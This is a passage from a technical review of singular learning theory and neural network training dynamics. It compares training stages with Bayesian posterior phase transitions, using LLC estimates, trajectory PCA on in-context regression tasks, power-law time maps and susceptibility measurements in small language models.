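An error that scales all LLCs by the same factor would leave their order intact, but the error may differ between stages. This data was not collected to test the same-order claim and neither confirms nor refutes it. The stages themselves are reproducible, since Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 and LR1 to LR5 in all five further runs of each model with different random seeds.

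### Stages in which complexity falls

The estimated LLC fell in stages LM3, LR3 and LR4. In the regression transformer, the falls in LR3 and LR4 together reversed about a third of the LLC's earlier increase. The loss also fell in all three stages, so at leading order these changes have no Bayesian antecedents.

Estimation error could explain the falls in the estimated LLC, but not easily. Random noise is unlikely to have caused them, because they recur across seeds. A shrinking gradient would raise the standard estimate, so it cannot have caused them. Changes in how steep the loss is could have, because localization hides a direction that becomes flatter even if its true contribution to the LLC stays the same. Repeating the estimates with several values of the localization strength γ would test this.

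The falls in the learning coefficient do not refute the antecedent claim if the network stayed within one phase. In stages LR3 and LR4, many weights in the regression transformer's final normalization layer went to zero, which made the network's output insensitive to other parameters. Because this continued for 280,000 steps and reduced the loss by only 0.12, it looks more like a slow simplification of one solution than a switch to another.

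Under this interpretation, the posterior would favor the simpler version from the start, but the optimizer would take a long time to reach it. The antecedent claim would still hold, but the network would not resemble the posterior during those 280,000 steps. To decide whether two checkpoints belong to the same phase, researchers can look for a path between them on which the loss never rises, trying a straight line first. They should choose this criterion before they know whether the LLC rose or fell.

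The same explanation is harder to apply to grokking, where the network computes different functions before and after the change. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo a prime p. The networks soon fitted their training examples but failed on new ones for a long time. The estimated LLC peaked during this delay, then fell while accuracy on new examples rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. This result is an average over 100 random seeds, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units.

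The paper explains the fall as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one, but its formulas do not establish this by themselves. They give an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896 in this experiment, for a general solution that uses all K hidden units, and at most pK/2, or 27,136, for memorizing solutions. These values would make the general solution more complex, but they are not fairly comparable because the memorizing formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed and so leaves out their complexity. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a general solution that uses fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower LLC. The evidence for falling complexity is therefore the measured curve, which depends on the estimator.

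If the curve is right, grokking contradicts the view that training always moves from simple to complex solutions, but it does not contradict the free energy formula. With a fixed dataset and equal training losses, the solution with the lower LLC has the lower free energy for large n, so the network moves towards the solution with the higher posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues use the theory this way and explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time. An antecedent would also require memorizing networks to have the higher posterior probability at some smaller sample size, which an experiment with one fixed dataset cannot show.

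The earlier phase is also hard to define in grokking. A network that has memorized 1,000 examples has not memorized the next 1,000, so the memorizing solution changes as n grows. The formula for a critical sample size compares two fixed solutions, each with its own loss and LLC, so it does not cover this case without further assumptions.

### A reinforcement learning agent with known regret

Elliott and colleagues used a grid environment with only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the agent's regret exactly and had to estimate only the LLC. They call the downward steps in regret and the upward steps in the estimated LLC "opposing staircases".

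Across 25 random seeds, the estimated LLC of the first strategy, moving up or left with equal probability, averaged 28.4, with a spread of 5.7. If this is the standard deviation across seeds, the average has a standard error of about 1.1, but a single run would give an unreliable Δλ. The LLC estimate drifted downward during the last phase in every run. This supports the view that complexity can fall within a phase, and it means Δλ depends on which checkpoint represents the phase.

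The formula also relies on a condition that the researchers proved only for the best policies. For solutions with higher regret, such as the early strategies, the condition must be verified separately. The researchers list this as a limitation of their predictions about critical sample sizes.

The environment would suit a full test of the order in which strategies are learned. In one experiment, the goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Increasing the share of episodes with a random goal increases the regret from ignoring the goal's position. Researchers could calculate how much each strategy reduces regret as this share changes, predict which strategies the posterior would skip, and check whether training skips them too. The published results confirm the direction of the changes in regret and LLC, but a ranking of strategies by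 increasing LLC would also fit these results.

### The order in which language models learn tokens

Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of text, in more than 110 runs. When they repeated runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at nearly the same time in each run. The test requires this stability because nobody can predict an order that changes from run to run.

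They also report that the learning order remained stable when they reshaped synthetic training data, and that their description of token learning holds across architectures, data mixtures and tokenizers. In the free energy formula, the frequency of a pattern affects its critical sample size, so whether a stable order conflicts with the formula depends on how much the mixture changes.

In the earlier example, two equally complex patterns that occur in a tenth and a hundredth of the examples have critical sample sizes of about 1,460 and 19,800. Doubling the frequency of the rarer pattern reduces its critical size to about 9,100, which leaves the predicted order unchanged. The order would reverse only if that pattern became more common than the other. At a fifth of the examples, for instance, its critical size would be about 647. If networks still learned the patterns in the original order after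 such a change, that would count against both the posterior account and the frequency account, and would suggest that some patterns are harder to learn or depend on others.

One new circuit may lower the loss on many tokens, and a single token has no LLC of its own. So researchers would first have to group the tokens by the structure that predicts them and then estimate the change in LLC for each group.

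The study nevertheless comes close to a large-scale comparison of training time with sample size. Besides following tokens through one long run, Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model on budgets from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens and fitted the same sigmoids with the amount of data in place of the training step. In both cases, many tokens had early transitions and progressively fewer had late ones. The two experiments could agree on how many tokens are learned at each point even if they differed in the order of those tokens. A rank correlation between the training step and the amount of data at which each token is learned would be more informative, ideally with the same model in both experiments. It would still compare trained networks with each other instead of with a posterior, and because the runs with more data also had more steps, a high correlation could reflect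 the number of updates.

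## Using trajectory principal components to time the switch between two solutions

Training is easier to compare with the posterior when there are only two solutions and researchers can write down exactly what each would output. They can then track a network's outputs from one solution to the other, find the training step at which the switch happens, and look for the same switch in the posterior as the sample size grows.

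### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) devised such a setting in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a list t of eight coefficients. Each input sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y) from one task, where x is a random list of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The network predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks at random, and every training sequence uses one of them.

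One way to solve the problem is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X and y are the inputs and outputs seen so far, and σ² is the noise variance. This method works equally well on tasks outside the list.

The other way is to memorize the M tasks and check which fit the examples. The estimate is then an average of the memorized tasks, weighted in proportion to exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is a task's total squared error on the examples so far. At σ² = 0.125, a task with an error of 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of one with an error of 1.5.

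For any finite number of training tasks M, memorizing them gives the lowest possible loss on those tasks. Two or three examples may be enough to identify a memorized task, but they cannot determine eight unknown coefficients. The advantage of memorizing shrinks as M grows and the memorized tasks cover more of the possible ones. Ridge regression is best on new tasks, so the loss on new tasks also indicates which solution a network uses.

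### From outputs to curves

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers in this setting, each with two layers and 2.65 million parameters. The number of tasks M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further network got a new task with every sequence (M = ∞). All networks started from the same parameters and trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 fresh sequences. The lists of tasks were nested, so every network trained on the first task.

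The researchers compared the runs by joint trajectory PCA, which has six steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs. Carroll and colleagues used 512 sequences from the task that all the runs share.
2. At each checkpoint, record the network's 16 predictions for every sequence as one row of 8,192 numbers.
3. Stack the rows from all checkpoints of all runs in one matrix. With 2,203 checkpoints per run, this gives about 53,000 rows.
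4. Subtract the average of each column and find the directions in which the rows vary most. These are the principal components.
5. Project each run's rows onto the first few components, which turns the run into a curve.
6. Calculate the predictions of ridge regression and of the memorizing solution for the same inputs, and project them too.

Ridge regression gives a single point, while the memorizing solution gives a different point for each M. Step 4 does not use these points, so the analysis does not assume any difference between the two solutions. The same steps work for measurements other than outputs, such as susceptibilities.

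### Adding networks at different sample sizes

Carroll and colleagues used the method only on training runs. To include the posterior, researchers could sample networks from it at n = 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, run them on the same 512 sequences, and project the outputs. Networks trained to convergence on n sequences could replace the samples, though such substitutes have drawbacks. Each M would then have two curves in the same plane, one marked with training steps and one with sample sizes.

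Principal components computed from training runs alone can misplace a posterior sample. If the posterior favors a solution that no run visits, like the hexagon in the toy model of superposition, most of what distinguishes that solution may lie outside the plane, and its projection could land next to an unrelated checkpoint. It is safer to include rows from both training checkpoints and posterior samples in step 4, with equal total weight for each kind, and to report how far each point lies from the plane.

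Posterior samples should also appear as separate points, not as an average. Near the critical sample size, some posterior samples use ridge regression and the others memorize. Their average lies between the two solutions, possibly where there are no samples, whereas a single network midway through training may itself give intermediate outputs.

To date the switch, researchers can calculate how far a network has moved from ridge regression to memorizing:

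p = (f − r)·(m − r) / ‖m − r‖²

Here f, r and m are the full rows of outputs for the network, ridge regression and the memorizing solution, so p is 0 at ridge regression and 1 at the memorizing solution. Training switches at the step where p passes 1/2, and the posterior switches at the n where half its samples have p above 1/2. Each M gives one pair of n and step. Since an unrestricted time map can fit any set of pairs in which the step increases with n, researchers should fit a simple map to some values of M and use it to predict the steps for the others.

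### Bends that random paths produce

PCA of a training trajectory can show a bend even if the network never switched between solutions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. After t of T steps, the walk's position on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/T).

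The walk's position on the first component therefore moves from one end to the other, while its position on the second goes out and comes back, turning exactly halfway through the walk. Plotted against each other, the two positions form a parabola. A network that moved towards one solution and then turned towards another could produce the same shape. Adding a constant drift to the walk changes only the first component, which then follows the drift. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training, the variance was spread over the components much as in a random walk with drift. Smooth processes other than random walks can produce distorted versions of the same curves.

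Several controls can separate a real switch from this artefact:

- **Shorten the run.** The bend in a random walk is always halfway, so it moves if researchers repeat the PCA on the first half of the checkpoints. A real switch stays at the same step.
- **Simulate random walks.** The simulated walks should have the same drift, step sizes and checkpoint spacing as the real runs. If they often bend as sharply, the bend is not evidence of a switch.
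- **Measure distances over all outputs.** Two points can coincide in the plane and still be far apart in the full space.
- **Use a measurement that does not involve PCA,** such as the loss on new tasks.

Carroll and colleagues used the last two controls. They treat the bends as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same points in training. Their curves hardly changed when they used as few as 16 input sequences instead of 512, but did change when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints, which leave out much of early training.

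### The detour through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues pooled 24 runs, and the first two components held 27.5% of the variance. The mathematics that gives 76% for a single random walk gives only about 7% for 24 independent random walks of equal size from one starting point. The runs therefore changed in common directions, although some of this must come from early learning that they all share.

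The first component followed the loss on the shared task and mostly reflected progress through training. The second corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and memorizing. The third to fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to it, which fits the idea that the two solutions differ most when there are few examples.

With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to the memorizing solution. With 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they ended in between. Networks trained on very few tasks went straight to the memorizing solution. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression, getting closer to it as the number of tasks increased, and then turned away. Three smaller architectures gave similar results.

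Carroll and colleagues list the step at which each network had its lowest loss on new tasks. In runs that end up memorizing, this is when the network starts to move away from ridge regression. The last column of the table gives the number of sequences seen by that step divided by the number of tasks.

| Tasks M | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Solution at the end | Sequences per task by that step |
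|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing | 164,000 |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing | 102,000 |
| 46 | 3,300 | memorizing | 73,000 |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing | 147,000 |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing | 118,000 |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between | 119,000 |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge | 80,000 |

As the number of tasks M rises from 16 to 128, the network departs from ridge regression later, as the free energy formula would predict if the critical sample size rises with M. But a rule based only on how often each task has appeared does about as well, because the number of sequences per task at departure varies by a factor of only about two while M varies by a factor of eight. This rule fails at M = 362, where the network still used ridge regression at the end of training, after each task had appeared about 424,000 times.

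The timing is harder to interpret because the learning rate rose steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps, and every departure in the table falls within that period. The rate was almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so equal numbers of steps do not represent equal amounts of learning. A time map for these runs has to correct for the changing learning rate.

### Loss and LLC of the two solutions

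Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free energy formula. With few tasks, they expect memorizing to have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so the posterior puts more weight on memorizing from the start. With more tasks, they expect memorizing to still have the lower loss but a higher LLC, so the posterior puts more weight on ridge regression until n is large enough. With very many tasks, the loss difference is so small and the LLC difference so large that the switch would happen only at an enormous n.

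The measurements support part of this. The loss difference between the two ideal solutions shrank as M increased. The researchers measured complexity by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks, using the M = ∞ network to represent ridge regression. The LLC of the memorizing networks rose with M and passed ridge regression's at about the values of M where the detour begins.

Above M = 32, however, the estimated LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising, even though a network with 128 tasks has four times as many to store as one with 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned an incomplete version of the memorizing solution. If the estimates are right, the later departures at M = 64 and M = 128 must come from the shrinking loss difference alone. The estimates may also be less reliable for the networks with few tasks, because their sampling chains had not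 fully settled. There is no estimate for the memorizing solution at M = 362 and above, because no network reached it.

The evidence from the LLC during training is also mixed. In some runs with a fairly small M, the LLC rose sharply around the step when the network left ridge regression, as expected if it was moving to a more complex solution. In runs with a larger M, this rise was weak or absent. The LLC of all the networks was falling around that time, which may have hidden the rise.

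Carroll and colleagues did not calculate critical sample sizes, and a test that used them would be demanding. If each fresh sequence counts as one example, the network with 128 tasks had seen 15 million examples when it began to leave ridge regression. A critical sample size that large would require an LLC difference about 910,000 times the loss difference. The loss here must be the negative log-likelihood of a whole sequence. With 16 predictions per sequence and a noise variance of 0.125, a difference in that loss is 64 times the difference in mean squared error, so using mean squared error instead would greatly inflate the predicted sample size.

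### A power-law time map

Wurgaft and colleagues also describe the switch in terms of posterior odds, but they fit the odds to the training steps. They used regression and two other problems. In one, a transformer sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. In the other, it labels an item using labeled examples. In all three problems, a network can either memorize the M tasks in its training data or use a general method that works on any task.

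They write the log odds of memorizing against generalizing after N training steps as

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

ΔL is the loss saved by memorizing, which the researchers calculate from the two ideal solutions. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing solutions. To estimate them, the researchers write each solution as a short computer program, add the data it needs, compress the result with four standard compressors, and take the smallest size in bits. The memorizing program includes a table of all M tasks, so its size grows with M. The three fitted parameters are α, β and γ.

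The quantity γN^(1−α) replaces the sample size, so it is a power-law time map. With α = 0, the effective sample size would be proportional to the number of steps. With α = 0.5, doubling the effective sample size takes four times as many steps. The researchers justify this form by noting that a network's loss typically approaches its final value as a power of the number of steps. Their derivation is loose because it adds up the loss that remains above the final value and treats the total as the loss that training has removed.

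The formula also predicts what the network will output, namely a mixture in which the memorizing solution has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and the general solution has the rest. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters separately for each of 72 combinations of problem, network width, sequence length and task dimension. Each combination included 11 training runs with different values of M. The predicted outputs matched those of the transformers closely:

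| Problem | Match with the transformers' outputs | Correlation between predicted weight and measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Labeling | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The position in the last column is a relative distance that is 0 at the general solution and 1 at the memorizing one. The formula has three parameters, whereas giving every combination of M and training step its own weight would often require more than 900. Removing any of the three made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicts that the network memorizes much too early, and without β, it penalizes complexity too heavily.

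The researchers left the earliest training steps out of the fit because the formula applies only once some mixture of the two solutions describes the network well. In three of the labeling conditions, the compressed programs for the two solutions were about equally long, although the transformers were clearly biased toward memorizing. The researchers multiplied the size of the general program by five in these conditions to get a good fit.

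### Held-out points and predicted switching times

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of M and training step and tested them on the remaining 20%. This guards against overfitting, but many held-out points are close to fitted points from the same run or from runs with a similar M, so any smooth surface with the right general shape might predict them well. Leaving out whole values of M would be a harder test, as would comparing the fit with another three-parameter curve, such as an S-shaped function of log N and log M.

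Predicting the switch in longer runs is more demanding. Setting η to zero gives the step at which the two solutions have equal weight:

N* = [log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

As M increases, the complexity difference grows and the loss difference shrinks, and the exponent, which is greater than 1, magnifies both effects. The predicted switching time therefore rises faster than M. In the urn problem, the researchers had trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 tasks. To check the prediction, they trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. The switching time did rise faster than M, but the last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

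These runs also used a learning rate that fell over time. With a constant learning rate, the networks' relative distance often levelled off before it reached the value for the memorizing solution, which the formula requires it to reach. Lowering the learning rate could correct this, but in the regression problem it worked when the rate first rose for 500 steps and failed when it rose for 5,000.

The time maps from different studies also disagree. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the step of closest approach to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.84 between 16 and 128 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found an exponent of 0.47 up to about 1,000 tasks. The learning rate schedules differed, and the time of closest approach is not the halfway time that Wurgaft and colleagues predict. Still, a map fitted in one setup cannot be assumed to hold in another. Wurgaft and colleagues fit a new map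 for each combination, and their result supports only a map shared across values of M within one setup.

### Compression size and the LLC

The good fit supports a Bayesian description of training in which two solutions compete and a fitted time map converts training steps into evidence. It does not show that the local learning coefficient (LLC) sets the complexity penalty, because the posterior odds in the formula compare two ideal programs, and the researchers neither sampled network parameters nor estimated an LLC.

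The penalties also differ in form. Wurgaft and colleagues subtract a constant for each M, while the free energy formula subtracts Δλ log n, which grows with the sample size. These forms are hard to distinguish from switching times when the exponent α in the time map is fitted. In the free energy formula, the switch depends on n/log n, which grows almost like a power of n between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, with an exponent that rises from 0.86 to 0.91. A small change in α can therefore offset most of the difference.

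The dependence on M and on the network is more informative. The compressed size of the memorizing solution keeps growing with the table of tasks, whereas Carroll and colleagues' LLC estimates levelled off above M = 32. Unlike the compressed size, the LLC also depends on the architecture. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider internal layers memorized more readily, and their fit accounted for this with a β that fell exponentially with width. To test the LLC version, researchers could measure the LLC of both solutions at each width, put those values into the formula, and drop β. If the formula still predicted the switching times, the LLC would explain the effect of width, which now requires a fitted parameter.

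### Whether networks with many tasks ever leave ridge regression

The posterior should eventually leave ridge regression for any finite M if some parameters achieve a lower loss, but researchers disagree about whether training does the same when M is large.

Raventós and colleagues reported a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main network. Training on more sequences made the network's outputs more like those of the memorizing solution below this threshold and more like those of ridge regression above it. In a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 did not move it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in a simplified model whose training curves can be solved exactly. Test loss rose during training with a task diversity of 10 and fell steadily with a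 diversity of 100.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such networks only get closer to the general solution. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both solutions during training, but they approached the memorizing solution faster, so the relative distance kept shifting towards it.

Both observations can be true of the same network, because its outputs also contain errors unrelated to the choice between the solutions. Suppose the network starts 5% of the way from ridge regression to memorizing, with an unrelated error of 0.4 in units of the distance between the two. Later it is 10% of the way, but the unrelated error has fallen to 0.2. Its squared distance to ridge regression has dropped from 0.1625 to 0.05, even though it has moved towards memorizing. The position p defined earlier excludes the unrelated error, so it measures drift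 better. But a drift from 5% to 10% does not mean that the network will reach 50%, especially as the curves can level off early.

Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons why their networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed at ridge regression, but reach no firm conclusion. The networks may lack the capacity to memorize so many tasks. Storing 362 tasks takes only 2,896 numbers, which is little for a network with 2.65 million parameters, but the network also has to compare the tasks with the examples. The runs may also have been too short, or the networks may have lost the ability to change late in training, when many of their weights may have collapsed towards zero. Finally, training may follow different principles from the posterior.

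If capacity is the reason, this does not conflict with the posterior, which also stays at ridge regression when no parameters can memorize well enough to beat it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for such a limit in a related problem. Their networks predict sequences from M Markov chains, which are random rules for how likely each of ten states is to follow another. With more than about 94 chains, the networks first learned a general method and then, given enough time, began to memorize. The delay grew roughly as (7,000 − M)^(−2), so it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks memorized, put the limit at about 5,000.

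Gibson and colleagues propose that networks above this limit keep the general method forever. They trace the limit to the part of the network that turns a recognized chain into predictions. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from this part lowered the limit by a factor of ten. But Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a finite switching time for every M at which memorizing has the lower loss. Long runs with M close to the proposed limit could distinguish the two accounts, because the switching time should rise without bound if the limit exists and keep growing at a moderate rate if the formula holds.

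The lower threshold, at 94 chains, depends on the optimizer. Below it, the networks began to memorize without first learning the full general solution. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the general solution, without changing the network itself, this threshold roughly doubled. The posterior is unaffected by this change, so it cannot by itself determine whether a network learns the general solution before memorizing.

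## Using susceptibilities to match stages

In the regression problem, researchers can locate a network between two solutions because they can calculate what each solution would output. Nobody can calculate this for the solutions inside a language model. Researchers can instead measure how each part of the network responds to small changes in the data, and compare these responses across training steps and sample sizes. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a response a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

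### How one head responds to one pattern

Suppose researchers replace a small share h of the training distribution with other text, such as computer code. The posterior shifts slightly, and so does the posterior average of any function φ(w) of the parameters. The susceptibility χ is the derivative of that average with respect to h at h = 0, divided by nβ.

Estimating it does not require a second posterior. The change in the data multiplies the posterior density by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h then gives

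χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the covariance is over the original posterior.

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For a single head, Baker and colleagues define φ as the rise in the overall loss when that head's weights change from their checkpoint values and all other weights stay fixed. The susceptibility measures whether the weight changes that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on the chosen pattern.

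Suppose half the samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.01 and the other half by 0.03. The loss on a pattern exceeds the overall loss by 1.00 in the first half and by 1.10 in the second. These two quantities differ from their means by 0.01 and 0.05, so their covariance is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and χ = −0.0005. At nβ = 30, replacing a tenth of the data with the pattern would reduce the average of φ from 0.02 to about 0.0185.

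Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a susceptibility after subtracting the head's average over all tokens. A negative value means damage to the head tends to make the pattern harder to predict, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive value means damage tends to make the pattern easier to predict, so the head probably hinders prediction. The sign can depend on a token's context. In scientific papers, one head had a positive susceptibility to "to" as an ordinary word and a negative one to "to" inside a formatting command.

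A Bayesian influence function is a closely related covariance that uses the loss on one example in place of φ. It measures how giving example i more weight changes the average loss on example j, and equals −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. A negative influence means that the extra weight helps the network predict j.

### Building and aligning the tables

Matching training stages to sample sizes takes six steps:

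1. Choose the patterns, and decide in advance which ones to leave out of the alignment.
2. At each checkpoint, estimate the susceptibility of every head to every pattern. This gives a table with a row for each pattern and a column for each head.
3. At each sample size n, draw networks from the posterior and make the same table for each, with the same sampler settings.
4. Subtract the response that all heads share.
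5. Find the checkpoint whose table is most similar to those at each n, and fit a simple increasing time map to these pairs.
6. Use the map to predict when the network's responses to the left-out patterns will change.

Suppose the tables at n = 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 best match those at training steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. A square-root map fits all three pairs. If the posterior's response to a left-out pattern changes at n = 9,000, the map predicts the same change at step 6,000. A change at step 12,000 would count against the map.

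Heads with the same number can play different roles in different networks, so comparing tables column by column would make two networks with the same circuit look different. In four runs of one small model, the second-layer heads that completed the induction circuit were 6 and 7 in the first run, 0 in the second, 6 in the third, and 1 and 3 in the fourth. One solution is to multiply each table by its transpose, which gives a similarity score for each pair of patterns that doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered.

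The fourth step matters because most of the variation is common to all heads. Baker and colleagues applied joint trajectory PCA to the susceptibilities of 16 heads to 13 kinds of text at 29 checkpoints. The first component affected all heads about equally and explained 85.8% of the variance, while the next two explained 10.8% and 1.6%. If all responses grow together during training, almost any increasing map will predict a left-out pattern fairly well. The alignment therefore needs to predict the pattern better than a map fitted to the overall loss alone.

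Patterns can also share tokens. A token that ends a word may be part of a repeated phrase, so leaving out repeated phrases removes those tokens from the word-ending pattern too.

### Why responses can peak at a transition

Lee and colleagues show that a covariance can rise sharply when two phases share the posterior. Suppose phase U has probability π and phase V has probability 1 − π. Let a and b be two losses, with averages a_U and b_U in the first phase and a_V and b_V in the second. The law of total covariance gives

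Cov(a, b) = π Cov_U(a, b) + (1 − π) Cov_V(a, b) + π(1 − π)(a_U − a_V)(b_U − b_V)

The first two terms sum to the average covariance within the phases. The last term appears because the value of one loss gives information about which phase a sample came from, and therefore about the other loss. Its factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the phases are equally probable, 0.09 when the split is 90 to 10, and close to zero when one phase has nearly all the probability.

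If the phases differ by 0.4 on one pattern and by 0.5 on another, the last term is 0.05 at an even split and 0.018 at a 90 to 10 split. It is largest for the examples on which the phases differ most, so a peak would also show which data are involved in the transition. The influence can also change sign, because the term makes it more negative when one phase is better on both patterns and more positive when each phase is better on one of them.

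The peak is narrow in n. In the earlier two-phase example, where B has a loss 0.01 lower than A's and an LLC 2 higher, the free energy formula gives these values:

| Sample size n | Posterior probability of B | π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3% | 0.025 |
| 1,200 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1,460 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1,710 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 99.5% | 0.005 |

Nested subsets that double in size would include 1,024 and 2,048 and miss almost the whole peak.

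### What local sampling leaves out

The derivation assumes samples from both phases, but in practice the sampler stays near one checkpoint. Baker and colleagues used SGLD with nβ = 30 and a localization strength of γ = 300. In a direction where the loss is flat, these samples spread only about 0.06 from the checkpoint. If a second phase has a loss 0.01 lower and lies at a distance of 1, the lower loss raises the log of the sampling density there by 0.3, while localization lowers it by 150. The chain will practically never reach that phase, even if the phase holds most of the full posterior's probability.

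The temperature is also much higher than that of the posterior at a realistic n. Baker and colleagues average the loss over the 1,023 predictions in a sequence, so nβ = 30 gives the data as much weight as 30 single-token predictions, or about 3% of one sequence. They use the same nβ at every checkpoint, regardless of how much data the network has trained on.

The susceptibility of a single head also cannot detect a second phase that requires changes outside that head, because φ holds all other weights at their checkpoint values. Forming an induction circuit requires such changes, since the circuit needs heads in two layers.

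Local tables therefore do not give the posterior at any n, but researchers can still use them in the matching procedure if they obtain the posterior networks by a separate method. To look for the peak, researchers would calculate the covariance of two pattern losses across many independent posterior samples at the same n. This takes little extra computation once the samples exist.

### Responses during the training of a small language model

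Baker and colleagues studied the 3-million-parameter language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had described. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each. Baker's team measured each head's response at the end of training to 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, then applied PCA to each layer separately. The first component again affected all heads alike and explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second.

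The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs. The corresponding data were induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats from earlier in the text although the second token seldom follows the first. An alignment that uses only overall similarity between tables could miss a component like this, which corresponds to a known circuit but explains little of the variance.

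Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked the same model's responses through training. The average susceptibility to induction patterns was small until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%. This timing agrees with the LLC plateaus, which indicate that the circuit formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000.

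The method also revealed a previously unknown structure. In a two-dimensional map of the responses, tokens that follow long runs of spaces moved apart from the other tokens, and by the end of training they formed a fin ordered by the number of preceding spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network counts spaces, though they have not identified the mechanism. All four training runs ended with such a fin, but the tokens broke away from the main body of the map and later rejoined it in only two of them.

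The induction curves had similar shapes in all four runs, so they are better suited to the test than the fin. Neither study measured a posterior at different sample sizes, so their curves provide only the training side of the comparison.

### Influence over training and retraining checks

Lee and colleagues tested their predictions in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects, such as dog, cat, sparrow and pine. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" changed sign during training. Early on, more weight on "dog" helped the network learn what animals have in common, which helped it learn about "sparrow" too. Later, the extra weight hindered learning about "sparrow", because the network was learning how mammals differ from birds.

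The researchers checked this by removing "dog" from the data and retraining. Over training, the change in loss on the other objects had a similar shape to the sampled influence. But they had chosen the sampler settings whose estimates correlated best with the retraining results, which partly explains the close match.

A second check removed "dog" for only 100 passes over the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about "cat" the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The sampled influence reached its extremes at about the same times. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. These checks show that the local measurement can predict the effect of a real change in the data.

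The peaks do not necessarily come from a split posterior, because Lee and colleagues obtained similar ones when they derived the influence from the equations of gradient descent, without using a posterior. In their network, the learned strength g of a pattern grows towards a target s at a rate proportional to g(s − g), which gives an S-shaped curve over time. Changing the weight of an example shifts this curve slightly in time, and the shift changes g most where the curve is steepest, at g = s/2. The expression g(s − g) has the same form as π(1 − π), so gradient dynamics alone can produce a peak of the same shape.

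Lee and colleagues used Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. Because the public checkpoints are far apart in the relevant period, they also trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on random token sequences whose second half repeats the first. The influence between repeated tokens in different sequences changed sharply just after the induction heads began to form, reached a peak and then stabilized. The influence between tokens that were not repetitions hardly changed.

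These experiments used the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two losses, which is a correlation. The predicted peak is in the covariance, and the correlation can have a different shape. A posterior split between the old and new phases would also explain only a temporary rise, so any part of the rise that lasts must come from changed covariances within the new phase.

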